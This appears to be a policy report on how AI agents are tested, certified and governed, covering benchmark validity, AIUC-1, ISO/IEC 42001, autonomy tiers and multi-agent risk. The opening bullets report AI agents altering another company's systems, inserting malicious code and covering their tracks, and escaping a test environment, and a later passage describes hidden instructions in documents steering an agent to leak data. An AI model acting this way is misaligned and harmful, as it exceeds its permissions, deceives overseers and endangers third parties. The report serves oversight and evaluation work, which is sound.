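- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's internal systems while a testing firm was evaluating it. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after the model's public release.
- The UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to cover its tracks.
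- Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 got out of its test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log them systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. The published cases can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published the number of test runs that went well, and a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

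### Simulated customers and unreliable scores

Testing an agent earlier helps only if the test measures the right thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects evidence of problems with the tasks, the simulated users and the scoring.

One study found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In the airline-booking part of one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

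Tests of customer-service agents often use a second AI model to play the customer, because testing with real people is slow and expensive. One study compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate at predicting results with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3%, compared with 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English.

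Finally, someone has to decide whether the agent succeeded. If two raters often disagree, the score depends on who did the rating. Simple agreement can be misleading, because raters who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each mark 90% of an agent's attempts as successful. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of attempts. If they actually agree on 91%, then

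κ = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a closely related measure, for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a product or has complied with a rule. In his survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. He estimates that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure, reported it incompletely or had none. The 80% estimate is less certain because the four raters (Caban and three AI models) gave figures ranging from 61% to 84%. Caban chose the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so neither result describes the whole field.

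Automatic scoring doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one study, a simple text search agreed with human raters barely more often than chance (κ = 0.049). The best AI judge reached 0.567, while two people reached 0.835. Fixed rules are consistent, but they can repeat the same mistake. Caban gives the example of a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France, which would always accept "Paris is not the capital."

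He argues that these problems multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a test should measure, the simulation 80% and the scoring 75%, the result preserves at most

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

Caban calls this formula a heuristic, not a theorem. He could not calculate it for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, because nobody has suitable figures for the scoring stage. The formula is a useful warning that one careful stage cannot make up for two careless ones, but using it as a legal standard would be risky.

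The EU AI Act requires systemic-risk evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but El Filali and Bedar point out that it gives little guidance on what this means. Regulators could at least require developers to name the scaffold, state who or what played the user, and report how well the raters agreed. A small firm could do the first two for almost nothing and the third by having two people score the same sample.

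### What a model test can rule out

The best argument for model tests is that they can set an upper bound on what agents can do. If a model cannot plan a cyberattack even with good tools, no refusals and many attempts, an agent that uses it probably can't either. One thorough test by the model's developer could then cover thousands of agents.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an evaluator can put an upper bound on a model's capabilities without an exact score. METR had no robust estimate of the model's time horizon, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, particularly since some of it came from the developer, but it may be enough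 when a model is far from the threshold.

Other evidence suggests that agents often do worse at real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's measurements imply. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results fit the idea that benchmarks give an upper bound on how well agents do real work, but they describe typical performance. A skilled attacker who builds a better scaffold and keeps only the successful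 attempts could do much better.

The bound holds only if the test scaffold is at least as good as any the agent will have. Astra's 62.7% was not an upper bound, because the same model scored 99.9% with a different scaffold. The model also has to stay the same, so a firm that fine-tunes it can't rely on the original result without checking what changed. If many agents could work together, the test has to include groups of agents. The bound can stop holding as scaffolds improve, which matters most for open-weight models because their developers can't withdraw them.

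Above all, a model test can rule out a harm by an agent only if the harm depends on an ability that the model lacks. Biological weapons and attacks on well-defended networks often require such an ability, so model tests suit rules about catastrophic risk. But any model that can issue a correct refund can also issue a wrong one, so the retailer has to test its refund agent with the tools and permissions the agent will actually have. The retailer can also limit its losses regardless of which model the agent uses. If its payment system enforces a limit of 50 refunds a day of up to $200 each, and the agent cannot change that limit, the retailer can lose no more than $10,000 a day through the agent's refunds.

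## Certificates and autonomy tiers for AI agents

A business that buys an agent may not have the staff, or enough access to the vendor's systems, to test it properly. With certification, an outside body could test the agent once and give every customer the result. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for certifying agents. Most of the rules discussed so far apply instead to models or to the companies that train them.

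### What AIUC-1 tests

The full requirements are in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The July release has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Some are optional. Six involve outside tests of the agent at least every three months, covering:

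- resistance to attacks, such as instructions hidden in text that the agent reads
- harmful outputs, such as offensive content or high-risk advice
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope
- other high-risk outputs on a list drawn up for that agent
- invented facts
- tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software

AIUC illustrates the last test with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, much like the retailer's agent in earlier examples. The retailer would have to show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its refunds are limited in rate or value, and that the system records every tool call. A tester would then try to make the agent issue refunds it shouldn't, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

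This covers the agent's tools and limits, unlike a test of the underlying model. Auditors also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited to audit against the standard.

AIUC-1 is weaker on catastrophic harm. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the basic evidence is the model developer's own test results. That is reasonable for a small company that cannot run such tests itself. But many developers of open-weight models publish no such results, and a start-up that has fine-tuned an open model would submit results for a different version. The start-up should at least have to show that its version still refuses dangerous requests.

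A certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the company keeps up the quarterly tests, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, a certified vendor. It covers a specific system, so a vendor with five agents may have a certificate for only one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that companies usually start with their riskiest agents and that the process typically takes four to eight weeks.

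### Who tests and who profits

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, the auditors collect evidence and write reports. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's staff also look for gaps at the start and help the company seeking certification fix them. AIUC may therefore end up testing protections it helped to design.

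In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were too generous. He adds that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the assessment covers.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani led insurance work at McKinsey and was chief operating officer of METR, according to AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M*.

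The reply is more convincing if AIUC bears more of each loss itself and if more certified companies buy its insurance. If a company buys only the certificate, AIUC risks its reputation but pays no claims.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and advises banks never to let a certificate replace their own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few testing companies could produce "correlated false confidence". *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to AI audit standards are insufficient and can even do harm. The conflict of interest in AIUC-1 would be smaller if a separate body accredited the auditors or another firm ran the tests. California's recognised verifiers will at least answer to a state agency.

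### Certifying the organisation instead

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers the management system an organisation uses for its AI work. According to Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, the organisation defines that system, assigns roles and identifies important risks and controls. Certificates last three years, and auditors carry out a check in each of the first two, according to startiso's training course *Module 5*.

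If the refund agent sometimes pays the wrong customer, an AIUC-1 tester might discover this by trying to make it happen. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would be more likely to ask whether the retailer had identified wrong payments as a risk, put someone in charge and learned from earlier mistakes, though a retailer could do all three and still have an unreliable agent.

However, the management standard covers things that a test of one agent does not, such as how the retailer decides which jobs to give to agents. It also has outside oversight, because the bodies that issue the certificates need accreditation themselves. A change of model matters less because the certificate doesn't depend on a particular model. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a vendor has both certificates. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that one firm can audit for both, since BSI also certifies organisations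 under ISO/IEC 42001.

### Scaling tests with autonomy

AIUC-1 adjusts its requirements to what an agent can do, but it does not grade autonomy. In myctrl.tools' April 2026 copy of the standard, *Third-party testing of tool calls* is mandatory for agents with an "automation" capability, while *Define AI risk taxonomy*, which requires classifying an agent's risks, applies to all agents.

Researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under one of them, "validated deployment", the amount of testing depends on how autonomous the agent is, how sensitive its field is and how much it can do. A hospital agent with little autonomy might therefore need more testing than a highly autonomous one that sorts holiday photographs. Using all three factors is fairer than autonomy alone, but a company that decides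 how to weigh them can argue for the result it prefers.

Governments are also working on agents. Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. AIUC cites the initiative and uses a definition close to NIST's, in which an agent takes self-directed actions towards a goal someone else has specified. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 leaves "AI agent" undefined, so a shared definition would help certification.

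Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring an agent's independence inside the model. They divide "agency" into three parts:

- preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks
- independent operation: how far it proceeds without asking people for clarification
- goal persistence: how firmly it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail

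They would train "probes", simple tools that read a property from a model's internal activity, on examples of each. A "slider" would then adjust that activity:

h ← h + αv.

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the direction associated with a trait such as goal persistence, and α is the size of the adjustment. On the proposed scale, an α of 1 would shift the probe's reading by one standard deviation on a calibration test.

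Regulators could then require tests tied to standard agency levels, to check that an agent stays controllable and within its level when someone attacks it. They could also set lower maximum agency levels for sensitive fields and ban agents above a fixed level.

The proposal is untested, and Boddy and Joseph accept that it needs empirical validation. They build on a study that used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status, but agency may be harder to isolate than these traits. They also expect a slider setting to mean the same thing in every model, but it may not if the standard deviation is calculated from each model's own results. An adjustment of one standard deviation might then make one model slightly more persistent and another reckless.

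Access is also a problem because a company that rents a closed model cannot see the model's internal activity, so only the developer could take the measurement. With an open-weight model, anyone could measure the level but could also remove the limit.

A measurement inside the model also misses controls outside it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that a scaffold can include approval checkpoints that govern the agent's autonomy. Two companies could use the same model at the same agency level, with one requiring approval for every payment and the other for none.

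An agent that needs human approval can also be more autonomous in practice than the approval requirement suggests. For example, an employee who has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may soon stop reading them.

It may be more useful to measure how much damage an agent could do. AIUC suggests that banks track the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and how long staff would need to detect and stop errors. Suppose an agent can make payments of up to $500 each, at most 40 times an hour, and staff take six hours to notice a fault. The most it could lose in that time is

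$500 × 40 × 6 = $120,000.

If staff noticed within half an hour, the figure would fall to $10,000 with no change to the model. A rule based on such figures would work less well for harms that are hard to price, such as leaked medical records.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose a manufacturer uses the same model in three ways. A research assistant reads market reports and writes summaries but cannot change anything. A payment agent checks suppliers' invoices and pays them. A purchasing agent negotiates with the suppliers' own agents and places orders.

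Reid and colleagues grade multi-agent systems by who governs the agents. The manufacturer might control every agent or share a marketplace with other firms under agreed rules, or its agents might meet unknown agents on the open internet. The table shows roughly what each scheme would mean for the three jobs.

| Scheme | Research assistant | Payment agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Limits on data access; quarterly tests for attacks, harmful or out-of-scope outputs and invented facts | The same, plus approved tools, transaction caps, call records and quarterly tool-call tests | The same as for payments, but no certificate for the group of agents |
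| ISO/IEC 42001 | One certificate for the manufacturer's management system | The same certificate, though the manufacturer should treat payments as a greater risk | The same certificate, which does not extend to the suppliers |
| Validated deployment | Fairly light testing | More testing, because the agent acts alone and handles money | More again, because its capabilities are broader |
| Boddy and Joseph | Tests at its agency level if regulators consider it high-risk | Tests at its agency level, with a lower limit if finance counts as sensitive | The same, with no measure for the group |
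| Reid and colleagues | Outside their scope, since it works alone | Outside their scope, since it works alone | Controls that depend on whether the firms share rules |

The research assistant and the payment agent might have the same agency level, since they use the same model. Boddy and Joseph's method would then distinguish them only by the field they work in. AIUC-1 and validated deployment separate them more clearly because both depend on what each agent can do.

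Light treatment for the research assistant is reasonable only if it cannot act. If it can search the web, a hidden instruction in a market report might make it put confidential information into a search query. The manufacturer should check the assistant's permissions before calling it "read-only".

### When the model, tools or prompts change

A vendor may change its agent many times during the life of a certificate. Under AIUC-1, the vendor decides which changes need formal approval. These changes should include choosing a new model, materially changing the agent's standing instructions, adding or removing safeguards, and anything else with a large effect, for example a 10% change in test results. The vendor tests the new version itself, and a named person approves it. These requirements control how the vendor makes changes but do not themselves suspend the certificate.

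If outside testers examine an agent every 13 weeks, a new version could run for almost 13 weeks before they test it. The average wait is six and a half weeks if a change is equally likely at any point between tests.

AIUC's advice to banks is more specific. It lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, including changes to tools, credentials, permissions, transaction limits, memory and interaction with other agents. The bank need not retest parts of the system that it can show are unaffected. If a change takes the agent outside its approved limits, the bank should reconsider its approval before using the agent more widely. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise recommends assessments at least once a year and after significant changes.

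The same approach would suit certificates. AIUC recommends that banks record the exact configuration they assessed and whether the agent is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. If the payment agent's certificate recorded these details, the agent would become "due for reassessment" when its model changed. The manufacturer could then lower the limit from $500 to $50 per payment until the agent passed its tests again.

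Supporters of AIUC-1 can reply that quarterly testing is frequent for a certification, and that AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. This schedule should reveal new kinds of attack and gradual declines in performance, though it is too slow to catch sudden changes. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

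The developer of a hosted model can update it without notice, so a vendor may not know that its agent has changed. This problem doesn't arise when the agent is built on downloaded weights.

### Agents from several firms

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent repeats an order when it gets no confirmation within a minute, and a supplier's agent treats each message as a new order. Both agents stay within their permissions and could pass their own tests, but the manufacturer might buy the same parts five times. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover.

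In a shared marketplace, the operator could test the agents together, keep a common log and require each agent to have a certificate. On the open internet, nobody has that authority. The manufacturer can still protect itself by restricting what its own agent may do, for example by letting it request prices but not place orders.

AIUC-1 suggests controls such as authentication between agents and logs of the tasks they delegate. AIUC also recommends that banks test interactions between agents. But an AIUC-1 certificate covers one company's system, and the meeting in Singapore concluded that managing risks across several agents still needed research. For now, a certificate for a purchasing agent provides useful evidence about that agent, but not about the market it trades in.

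Many firms may also use the same model. AIUC wants regulators to track such shared dependencies, which complicate its founders' argument about insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $10 million, in a typical year. If they all depend on one flaw in a shared model, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of

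1,000 × $1 million = $1 billion.

The average is still $10 million a year, but an insurer with $50 million in reserve could not pay the $1 billion. Because the insurer can't lose more than it has, its incentive to prevent the worst case is weaker than the total damage would justify. Requiring larger reserves, or a limit on how many customers depend on one model, would reduce this problem.

### Whether certified agents cause fewer incidents

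The founders base their argument on incentives, and Boddy and Joseph support a similar argument with the example of car insurers, who pushed for airbags. Neither AIUC's filing nor Zeltser's review compares how often certified and uncertified agents cause harm.

A fair comparison would be difficult. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, so their agents might have caused fewer incidents even without it. Certified companies may also keep better logs and so record more incidents than others.

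Small numbers are another problem. Suppose 20 certified agents cause five incidents in a year, and 20 similar uncertified agents doing the same amount of work cause ten. If certification made no difference and the incidents were independent, the certified group would still have five or fewer of the 15 incidents about 15% of the time.

AIUC is well placed to gather better evidence because it tests and insures agents. It could publish the number of incidents per million tool calls for each agent before and after certification, excluding agents whose underlying model changed in between. It has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common classification of incidents and near misses, which would let other insurers publish comparable figures.
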